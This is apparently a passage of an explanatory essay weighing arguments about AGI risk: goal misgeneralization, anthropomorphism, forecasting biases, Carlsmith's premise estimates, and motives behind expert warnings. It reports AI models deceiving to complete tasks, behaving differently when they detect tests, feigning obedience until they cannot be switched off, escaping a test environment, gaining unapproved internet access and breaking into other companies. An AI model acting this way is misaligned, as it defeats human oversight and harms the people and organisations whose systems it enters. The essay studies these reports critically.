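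A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes one such test, by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. When they moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to collect it. The experiment supports both sides, because training instilled the wrong goal and a small change to the training corrected it.

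Developers can test a system, find that it has the wrong goal and retrain it, whereas natural selection could not adjust the human brain for contraception before contraception existed. Training also adjusts the connections inside a network directly, while natural selection can only change genes, which influence how a brain develops. These differences considerably weaken the analogy with evolution, because they concern the feature of evolution that made its results diverge from what it selected for.

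Even so, the researchers could only correct the program because they knew that the coin had always been on the right-hand side. With an AGI, people may not notice such a coincidence until it no longer holds. For example, an AGI that does what people want could behave just like one that does so only while they can still switch it off, until they lose that ability. Developers can simulate a loss of control, but a capable system may recognise the simulation.

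Belrose and Pope think this worry rests on a mistake about goals. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot produce a frog that aims at flies rather than at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who replied that there is no precise fact about which of the two a frog aims at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they were likely to meet, and training only has to produce AI that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

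The reply works for frogs in ponds, but in a laboratory a frog will snap at a moving pellet and can starve among flies that don't move. However we describe the frog's goal, its behaviour goes wrong when conditions change, and an AGI would change the conditions in which it operated. The comparison with evolution is a reason to expect some such failures, but it is little help in predicting how large they would be, and it is no reason to expect an AI to turn against people in particular.

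### Models that learned from human writing

Yudkowsky wrote his warning long before language models. A language model learns by predicting what people wrote, so asking what a person would write is often a good way to predict its output. Its text can be resentful, power-hungry or kind because people have written all of these kinds of text, including many stories about machines that rebel. If the model also controls a computer, it might, without feeling anything, do what an angry person would do. Developers have deliberately aimed at the human part of the space of possible minds, so the size of that space is no argument against expecting humanlike behavior.

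The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide when it is justified to say that a machine wants something. People can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, as they do with a falling stone, or from its design, as they do with an alarm clock. They can also take the "intentional stance", treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player can predict that a computer will protect its queen because it "wants" to win, which is more practical than tracing its circuits. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

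By this standard, anthropomorphism is an error only when a simpler description predicts as well or better. A user who insults a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations, and believes that it resents him, would wrongly expect worse answers in their next conversation. But the belief that the chatbot "wants" to finish the program it is writing may predict quite well what it will do when it meets an error.

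In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry notes that biologists use "deception" for false signals that benefit the deceiver, even when the deceiver is a moth that doesn't know its wing patterns are misleading. A model that makes a false statement because similar statements are common in its training text gains nothing by it. But if a model makes false statements only when they help it finish a task, "deception" is a useful description because it predicts when the model will make another.

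Belrose and Pope share Dennett's view that goals are a way of describing behaviour, and they warn against inferring a system's goals from a label on one of its parts. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice suit. Its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits, but it would not blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all future operations. It would be more likely to pick a plan that exploits a flaw in its risk estimate, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. Carlsmith responds that some goals are more than patterns in behaviour. A person who buys a ticket to New York has a mental representation of being there and works out how to get there. He thinks that if AI systems plan this way, their goals are as real as a person's for judging the risk of scheming. Cappelen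 and colleagues report that Cappelen and Dever go further and hold that current language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that AI models had sometimes acted outside their instructions during tasks. This is evidence against Zador and LeCun's claim that machines without evolved instincts will stay under command, but the behaviour alone doesn't show its cause. A model may have imitated what people do in similar situations or broken a rule because that helped with the task, or its training may have rewarded results that earlier models had reached by breaking rules.

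These explanations predict different behaviour, so researchers can test them. If a model breaks a rule because doing so helps with its task, it should stop when breaking the rule no longer helps. If it is imitating people, its behaviour should depend on whether the situation resembles a familiar story, even when breaking the rule would help just as much either way. Which explanation is correct may change as developers rely less on human text and more on rewarding models for completed tasks, because a model trained mainly through such rewards is less likely to work the way a person would.

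## Is a claim about AGI less likely because it sounds strange, or more likely because the story is detailed?

People who rely on the absurdity heuristic judge whether a claim is true by whether it sounds ridiculous. Claims about AGI often sound ridiculous because people have met them only in science fiction. Carlsmith, who later wrote a long report on the danger of advanced AI, laughed when someone told him about it in 2013 and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*.

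Fiction can also make a claim more believable through the availability heuristic. *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of an online book about superintelligence, describes a 1978 study in which participants thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. Accidents and murders are more vivid, so examples of them come to mind more easily.

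Nobody has met a superintelligence, so the examples that come to mind are fictional. A good film needs a fight that either side could win, so the machines send out humanoid robots and the heroes find a weakness. Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly went extinct and no other civilisation replaced it. Films may therefore lead people to overestimate both the chance of a war with robots and the chance of winning it. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that repetition may also lead people to believe headlines about doom, or companies' assurances that their products are safe, whether or not there is good evidence for either.

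In both heuristics, people use fiction to answer a factual question. Some reject a claim about AGI because it sounds like a film, and others accept it because the film is easy to remember. Neither reason is evidence about AI, because screenwriters choose plots that will sell tickets and would probably have written much the same ones if AGI were impossible. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine in 1895 and atomic bombs in 1914, and only the bombs have been built.

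Avoiding anything that resembles fiction can also mislead people. Carlsmith recalls that he once failed to imagine talking to an intelligent machine, even though he had already used Siri and chatbots. He had assumed the real future could not look like anything in science fiction, so he pictured almost nothing.

### When strangeness is fair evidence

Most strange claims are false, and nobody has time to investigate them all. Scott Alexander once mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper about as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was relying on the absurdity heuristic. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he answered that every argument eventually relies on it. He could calculate that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check what they have paid for other buildings, but that assumes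 they are not hiding some amazing new technology. At some point he has to dismiss the remaining possibility as too silly to check.

Alexander quotes Yudkowsky on when this heuristic fails. A helium balloon seems to break the rule that objects fall, but anyone who knows why objects fall can calculate that the balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation. The same applies when other good evidence contradicts a first impression. The heuristic also fails when the future turns out very different from the present. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had told investors that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, as it did in 1915.

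Yudkowsky concludes that people who called predictions absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". His examples don't show this, because he chose predictions that came true. Inventors also promised perpetual-motion machines, and everyone who dismissed them was right. A fair test would take all the predictions that sounded absurd in, say, 1900 and count how many came true.

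Perpetual motion contradicts the conservation of energy, a thoroughly tested law, while de Forest's claim about radio was merely unfamiliar. AGI is also merely unfamiliar. The human brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics forbids a machine that thinks as well as a person, though this doesn't show that anyone is about to build one. Cowen argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that most Americans alive today have never experienced truly radical technological change. If he is right, their sense of what is normal comes from an unusually calm period, which is a reason to put even less weight on unfamiliarity.

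Alexander suggests that people test their sense of the absurd by writing down predictions. If a third of the events they gave a 1% chance end up happening, they are dismissing too much. He also advises asking why a claim came up. Someone who picks the number 282,058 for no reason can immediately dismiss the idea that a random draw from a million numbers will match it. A claim that people have reached by studying a subject deserves more attention.

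Suppose that one strange claim in a thousand is true, and that people who study such claims accept half of the true ones and one in a hundred of the false ones. Out of 2,000 strange claims, they would accept one true claim and about 20 false ones. A claim they accept therefore has roughly a 5% chance of being true, which is about 50 times as high as before anyone studied it. A 5% chance is low enough to ignore if the claim is about a new diet, but not if the claim is that everyone might die.

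### When nobody knows what will happen

Other people dismiss the danger of AGI because the future is uncertain. Cowen argued in the same essay that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine.

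He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that would not reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion, would not show that the chance of an attack is only 1%. The items are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the apparent chance further by inventing more, just as people can change the apparent chance of a helpful AI by dividing its possible goals differently.

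Treating the danger as zero until someone proves it exists would also be wrong. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, although nobody had yet studied whether it did. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone has looked where evidence would probably have turned up.

Uncertainty doesn't show that things will go badly, either. Alexander says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%, but this can't be right for every such statement. At most one of "AGI will kill everyone", "AGI will make everyone rich" and "AGI will change very little" can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Giving each a 50% chance would make the total 150%. His own estimate at the time, a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, needs support from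 arguments about AI, as any other estimate does.

Cowen's essay contains a better argument, which Alexander quotes but does not answer. Cowen argues that it is easier to describe how something is destroyed than how a complicated society holds together, so people who reason about the distant future for long enough tend to become pessimistic. If this is true, some of their pessimism comes from what is easy to imagine, as the availability heuristic predicts. That would be a reason to trust such reasoning less, but it would not show how large the risk is or that going ahead with AI is wise.

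Cowen also objects to the remedies. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he says that people who worry about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to lower a risk that is far from certain. This could be a good objection to a harsh law even if the risk were 10%, but a poor one to a minor precaution even if the risk were 1%. But to weigh a law's harms against the danger, Cowen would need at least a rough idea of how probable the danger is, and he had argued that nobody can foresee such things.

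### Why details persuade

Cowen makes fun of nine-part arguments for AI doom. Long arguments do have a weakness, because each part could be wrong, yet adding parts to a story can make it more convincing.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 students as a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

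Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked another group to rate the probability of each statement on a scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the longer statement higher. When the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% made the error. When students were asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one.

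Statistical training helped only when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error when they rated the statements on a scale. But when Tversky and Kahneman placed the two statements in a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science did about as badly as everyone else.

People made this error even in subjects they knew well. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians about cases such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, for which shortness of breath is a typical symptom and partial paralysis a very unusual one. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Nearly all of them confirmed they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too. Tversky and Kahneman explain such errors by the representativeness heuristic,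 in which people judge how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Feminism fits the picture of Linda, so adding it makes the whole description seem more likely.

Another of their experiments, which Yudkowsky describes in *Conjunction Fallacy*, was closer to forecasting AGI. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked some professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its question required an additional event.

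No analyst saw both questions, so the result doesn't show that any individual contradicted themselves. Analysts in the first group may not have thought of Poland. A detailed story can improve a forecast by reminding people of something that could happen. But someone who learns of a new way for relations to break down should also raise their estimate of a breakdown from any cause, and that estimate must be at least as high as their estimate for the story.

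*AI 2027* contains many such details. A fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research, and Chinese spies steal one of its models. The theft makes the story more vivid, but automation together with a theft can't be more probable than automation alone. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky asks of a similar prediction of an arms race, "how do you know it will be China?" If a scenario makes 20 claims, and each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all 20 are true is about 12%.

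That calculation doesn't refute the main claim of *AI 2027*, because AI could take over AI research even if the theft in the scenario never happened and every date were wrong. The AI Futures Project has defended its detailed approach by arguing that concrete predictions let people check later who was right, and forecasters have already begun to score the scenario's predictions. Writing out each step can also reveal one that doesn't work. These are good reasons to write a detailed scenario, but they don't make it more probable than a vague one.

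### Multiplying cautious estimates

One way to resist a persuasive story is to estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the claim that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, roughly meaning a drastic reduction in the value of humanity's future. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he compares his estimates with those that the forecasting company Good Judgment collected from superforecasters. The illustrative "slightly higher" column below adds ten percentage points to each of his first five estimates and five to the last.

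| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Slightly higher | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| AI that will not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 58% |
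| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 13% | 0.2% |

Few people could say with confidence that a premise has a 65% chance of being true rather than 75%. Yet raising every estimate by ten percentage points makes the 5% result two and a half times as large, and lowering them all by ten points reduces it to less than 2%, so the 5% figure is much less certain than it looks. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to over 10% by May 2022.

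Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can also produce an estimate that is systematically too low. People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. Someone who splits an argument into ten premises and assigns each a probability of 90% ends up with 35%. With twenty premises, the result is 12%, even if the extra ones are almost certain. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

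An even larger error is to ignore how the premises are connected. The chance that *A* and *B* are both true is the chance of *A* multiplied by the chance of *B* given that *A* is true. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of five things has a 90% chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each then has a 50% chance of going wrong on its own, and multiplying the five chances gives about 3%. But once one thing has gone wrong, control is probably hard, so the chance that the second goes wrong rises to 82%, and the chance for each later one rises to almost 90%. The true chance that all five go wrong is about 30%. Carlsmith's premises are conditional for this reason, but he warns that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true.

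A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. Developers without strong incentives might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, or AI that lacks one of the listed abilities might still seize power. Carlsmith therefore regards his estimate as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind, though he would worry much less if one of the premises proved false.

People tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them happens. *Not Built to Think About AI* infers that people will be too optimistic about AI, because a good outcome requires many things to go right and there are many ways for it to go wrong. But in Carlsmith's argument, a catastrophe also requires many things to happen, so the same tendency could make people too pessimistic.

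*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggests starting from what people must achieve to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. Someone who lists five necessary achievements and gives each an 80% chance will get a 67% chance of failure. Those estimates look as moderate as Carlsmith's. Multiplying moderate estimates makes any outcome look unlikely if it is divided into enough steps, so people can use this method to attack or defend almost any long argument.

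Refusing to divide a claim into steps doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide how many things have to be true, as Carlsmith replied to critics of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also restated the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well, and tried to make his estimates from the different versions agree. If the estimates differ, a forecaster can look for the premise responsible.

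Dividing the argument into premises also shows where people disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises but gave lower probabilities for the other three. The fifth premise lowered their result the most. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that systems which had already caused enormous damage would go on to disempower humanity permanently, while the superforecasters gave 5%. They apparently expected people to recover from such a failure.

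The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their median answers. They may have distrusted the multiplication, but medians can produce such a gap even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. The first answers 100% and 20%, the second 20% and 100%, and the third 20% for both. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But two of the three people think there is a 20% chance that both premises are true, so the median overall estimate is 20%.

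### Worry that people can see coming

Carlsmith later found a different fault in his 5% estimate. He had given a 65% chance that developers would be able to build such powerful AI by 2070, which implied that the risk of catastrophe if they could was only about 8%. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He concluded that his estimate had been too low from the start.

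A person's present estimate has to be consistent with what they expect to think later. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that they will later put the risk of catastrophe at 50%. Their estimate today must then be at least 30%, because 60% of 50% is 30%, and any risk in the other possible futures adds to that.

Carlsmith, writing before GPT-6 existed, imagines someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate should already be 42%. But if they rely on how frightening AI feels at the time, they might say 10%. He compares this to soldiers who know before a war that some of their friends will die, but do not fully take it in until they reach the trenches. For a similar reason, an AI catastrophe may sound absurd until people have used a powerful system, even if they had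 expected that system all along.

The same reasoning limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. If someone at 1% thought they had a 60% chance of later reaching 2%, that possibility alone would put their present estimate at 1.2% or more, which contradicts the 1% they started with. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that their estimate will become *x* times as large. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%.

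People can still be consistent when they predict which way their opinion will probably move. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. This is consistent because there is also a 20% chance that they will see the sign and their estimate will fall to zero. Similarly, someone who expects AGI but thinks it is probably safe may reasonably expect to become slightly more worried. But if their estimate of the risk jumps to 50% when AGI arrives exactly as they expected, their earlier estimate was probably wrong.

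The rule is less helpful for extremely small probabilities. A person asked for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then change it to one in 10<sup>40</sup> without having learned anything. The new figure is ten billion times larger, but this only shows that people can't produce meaningful probabilities that small on demand.

The rule also assumes that people will judge better later. Someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem likely once the plane takes off, but that is no reason to think it likely now. Carlsmith trusts his future judgement about AI because he will have seen more evidence by then. A sceptic could reply that fluent machines frighten people more than they should, since people easily mistake fluency for understanding. Someone who expects to become more worried has to decide whether their present estimate is too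 low or their future fear would be exaggerated.

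## Should claims about AGI be judged by who makes them?

Few people have time to work through a long argument, so many judge a claim about AGI by who makes it. The head of an AI company who warns of extinction may have shares to sell, and a professor who dismisses the warning may have a reputation to protect.

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but other chemists later confirmed by experiment that the molecule is a ring.

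Motives matter more when listeners have to take a speaker's word. Testimony is evidence only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. A dealer who calls every used car reliable gives a buyer no reason to think better or worse of any particular car. If the dealer also hands over a mechanic's report that the buyer can check, the dealer's motives matter much less.

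### Marketing, reputation and religion

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) makes the milder case that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product, because a technology that could end civilisation can surely handle a customer's email.

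Both writers explain why a company might exaggerate, which is a reason to trust its claims less but not evidence that AGI is safe. A past false alarm is more informative. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* describes how OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 as too dangerous. OpenAI later released the model, and the only result was more public curiosity about the company. Serazio's own research fits the marketing theory less well. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, though a company might tell investors something different.

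Sceptics have motives too. A researcher who has said for years that AGI is remote has a reputation to protect, but so does Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for two decades. Both have a reason not to change their minds, so reputation can't show which of them is right. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) defends company leaders who warn about AI against the charge of self-interest, yet mentions in parentheses that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun's financial interest should be given the same weight as Anthropic's.

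Other critics compare believers in AI catastrophe to a sect. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking the risk seriously, cites a Washington Post article whose critics said that such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". Some people do expect AI to bring a day of judgement, and others expect it to abolish death, but a prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true. The comparison would be useful if it described how the group treats evidence. If members lose friends or jobs when they express doubts, their agreement is weaker evidence, whether they predict doom or paradise. Critics would have to show that this happens, which they can't do by listing similarities to religion.

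### Evidence of conviction

People with nothing to sell also warn about AGI, which suggests that the warnings are not only marketing. Alexander points to the latest AI Impacts survey, most of whose respondents were academics. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed.

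Amodei held this belief before there were any shares, so a share price can't have caused it, though it could affect when and how forcefully he repeats it. Alexander goes too far when he says that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey can't support that comparison because it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies.

Another test is what people give up. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains that giving up something valuable can reveal how much someone cares, because people who care less won't give it up. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that, for AI developers, it also matters how hard it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

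In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he left two months before he would have received any shares. Someone who only wanted to profit from Anthropic's rising value would have stayed. He still has a financial interest, though, because he holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. People who leave because they think the danger is exaggerated rarely make the news, so the best-known departures are a poor sample of opinion.

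*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. That would be an odd way to attract investors. A defender of the theory that such statements are marketing could cite studies, mentioned in The Straits Times, in which admitting weaknesses made an argument more persuasive. But if boasts and confessions both count as marketing, nothing an employee says could count against the theory.

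### The employees' letter and the training pauses

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", was a much less risky signal to send. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

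The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the evening it appeared. The others may have disagreed, not heard of it yet, or worked in jobs far from research. Ambiguous wording also attracts more signatures but makes it harder to tell what each signer believes. Nate Soares complained that the letter's phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the end of humanity.

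A company that wanted to slow down would support such a letter, but so would one that wanted credit for caution without slowing down. A company that refuses to slow down while its rivals continue isn't necessarily insincere, though. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A sincere company in that position would ask for rules that bind its rivals too.

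OpenAI's training pauses were a bigger sacrifice, because they gave those rivals time to catch up. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

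However, OpenAI's agents had broken into at least two other companies in July. Any firm whose product did that would have to stop and fix it, whether or not its directors feared extinction, and few customers would want a model that goes beyond its instructions. So the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes failures of control seriously, but weak evidence about whether its leaders fear extinction. Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company does internally. METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

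Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also ruled out listing the company's shares in 2026 and gave safety as the main reason, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026). If the warnings were meant to attract future shareholders, it would be strange to use them as a reason to delay the listing. But Globes notes that OpenAI may have planned the delay anyway, and Anthropic went on preparing its own listing.

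### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Even a sincere and accurate warning could do harm if it drew attention away from something more urgent. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this objection, which they call the Distraction Argument, from an editorial in Nature, a blog post by David Thorstad and an article by the journalist Tate Ryan-Mosley. It starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

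- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
- It helps companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The other premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from real harms that AI causes today, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. It follows from the two premises that the talk does distract people, so a critic of that conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

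Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in tobacco and energy policy, where they usually played risks down. Companies do not always steer discussion towards the future. In 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In the same year California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

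They also doubt that these effects would necessarily distract anyone, because the amount of attention is not always fixed and worry about one risk can increase interest in others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data could help people now but do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023. That is a reason to check their reasoning, but not to reject it. Some of their evidence is thin. A company's apology after a public scandal is weak evidence of what it tells legislators in private, and their evidence from California covers only one state. They also cite steady or growing Google searches about AI ethics, which can't show how much interest there would have been without the warnings. Even if the Distraction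 Argument were sound, it would show only that people should talk about the danger less, not that the danger is small.

An experiment can estimate what people would have thought without the warnings. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

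The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
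| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| They would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| They would have a large impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *P* value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, about three *P* values would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck alone.

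One estimate does suggest distraction. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted *P* value narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate and unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely. Participants consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

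The experiments are less informative about institutions, because a participant can raise every rating at once while a legislature has to divide limited time among issues. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open whether the warnings affect funding, regulation or the choice of experts. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

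### What experts can tell us

Coxon told Mills that AI models know when people are testing them, and that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. He was describing something he had seen at work, so outsiders have good reason to believe him. But his warning about the end of the decade is a forecast. Training models teaches a researcher a lot about them, but not how governments behave in an emergency or how quickly businesses change.

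Most predictions about AGI combine questions from several fields. AI researchers are best placed to judge whether a training method is still producing gains or whether a model behaves differently under observation. Economists know more about adoption, and political scientists about treaties. Forecasting is a separate skill, and a record of past predictions is better evidence of it than a job title.

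Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that after Coxon's resignation people assumed that those who make the technology must know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The complaint is reasonable when applied to forecasts. But Prospect also argues that the real reply to the warnings is about how they are framed, not how probable they are. That can't be right, because the framing doesn't affect whether people could control an AGI.

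Credentials don't help when equally qualified experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Alexander reports that Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50% and that Bengio fears a catastrophe, while LeCun is not worried. Swoboda and colleagues observe that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

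Averaging experts' estimates doesn't resolve their disagreement, because the result depends on the method. If one expert says 30% and another says 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 15%. Another common method multiplies the two experts' odds and takes the square root, which gives a probability of about 0.65%. The two results differ more than twentyfold. It is more useful to find the premise the experts disagree about and ask who has evidence on it. For example, LeCun expects developers to build dependable drives into AI, and other researchers can test whether anyone knows how to do that.

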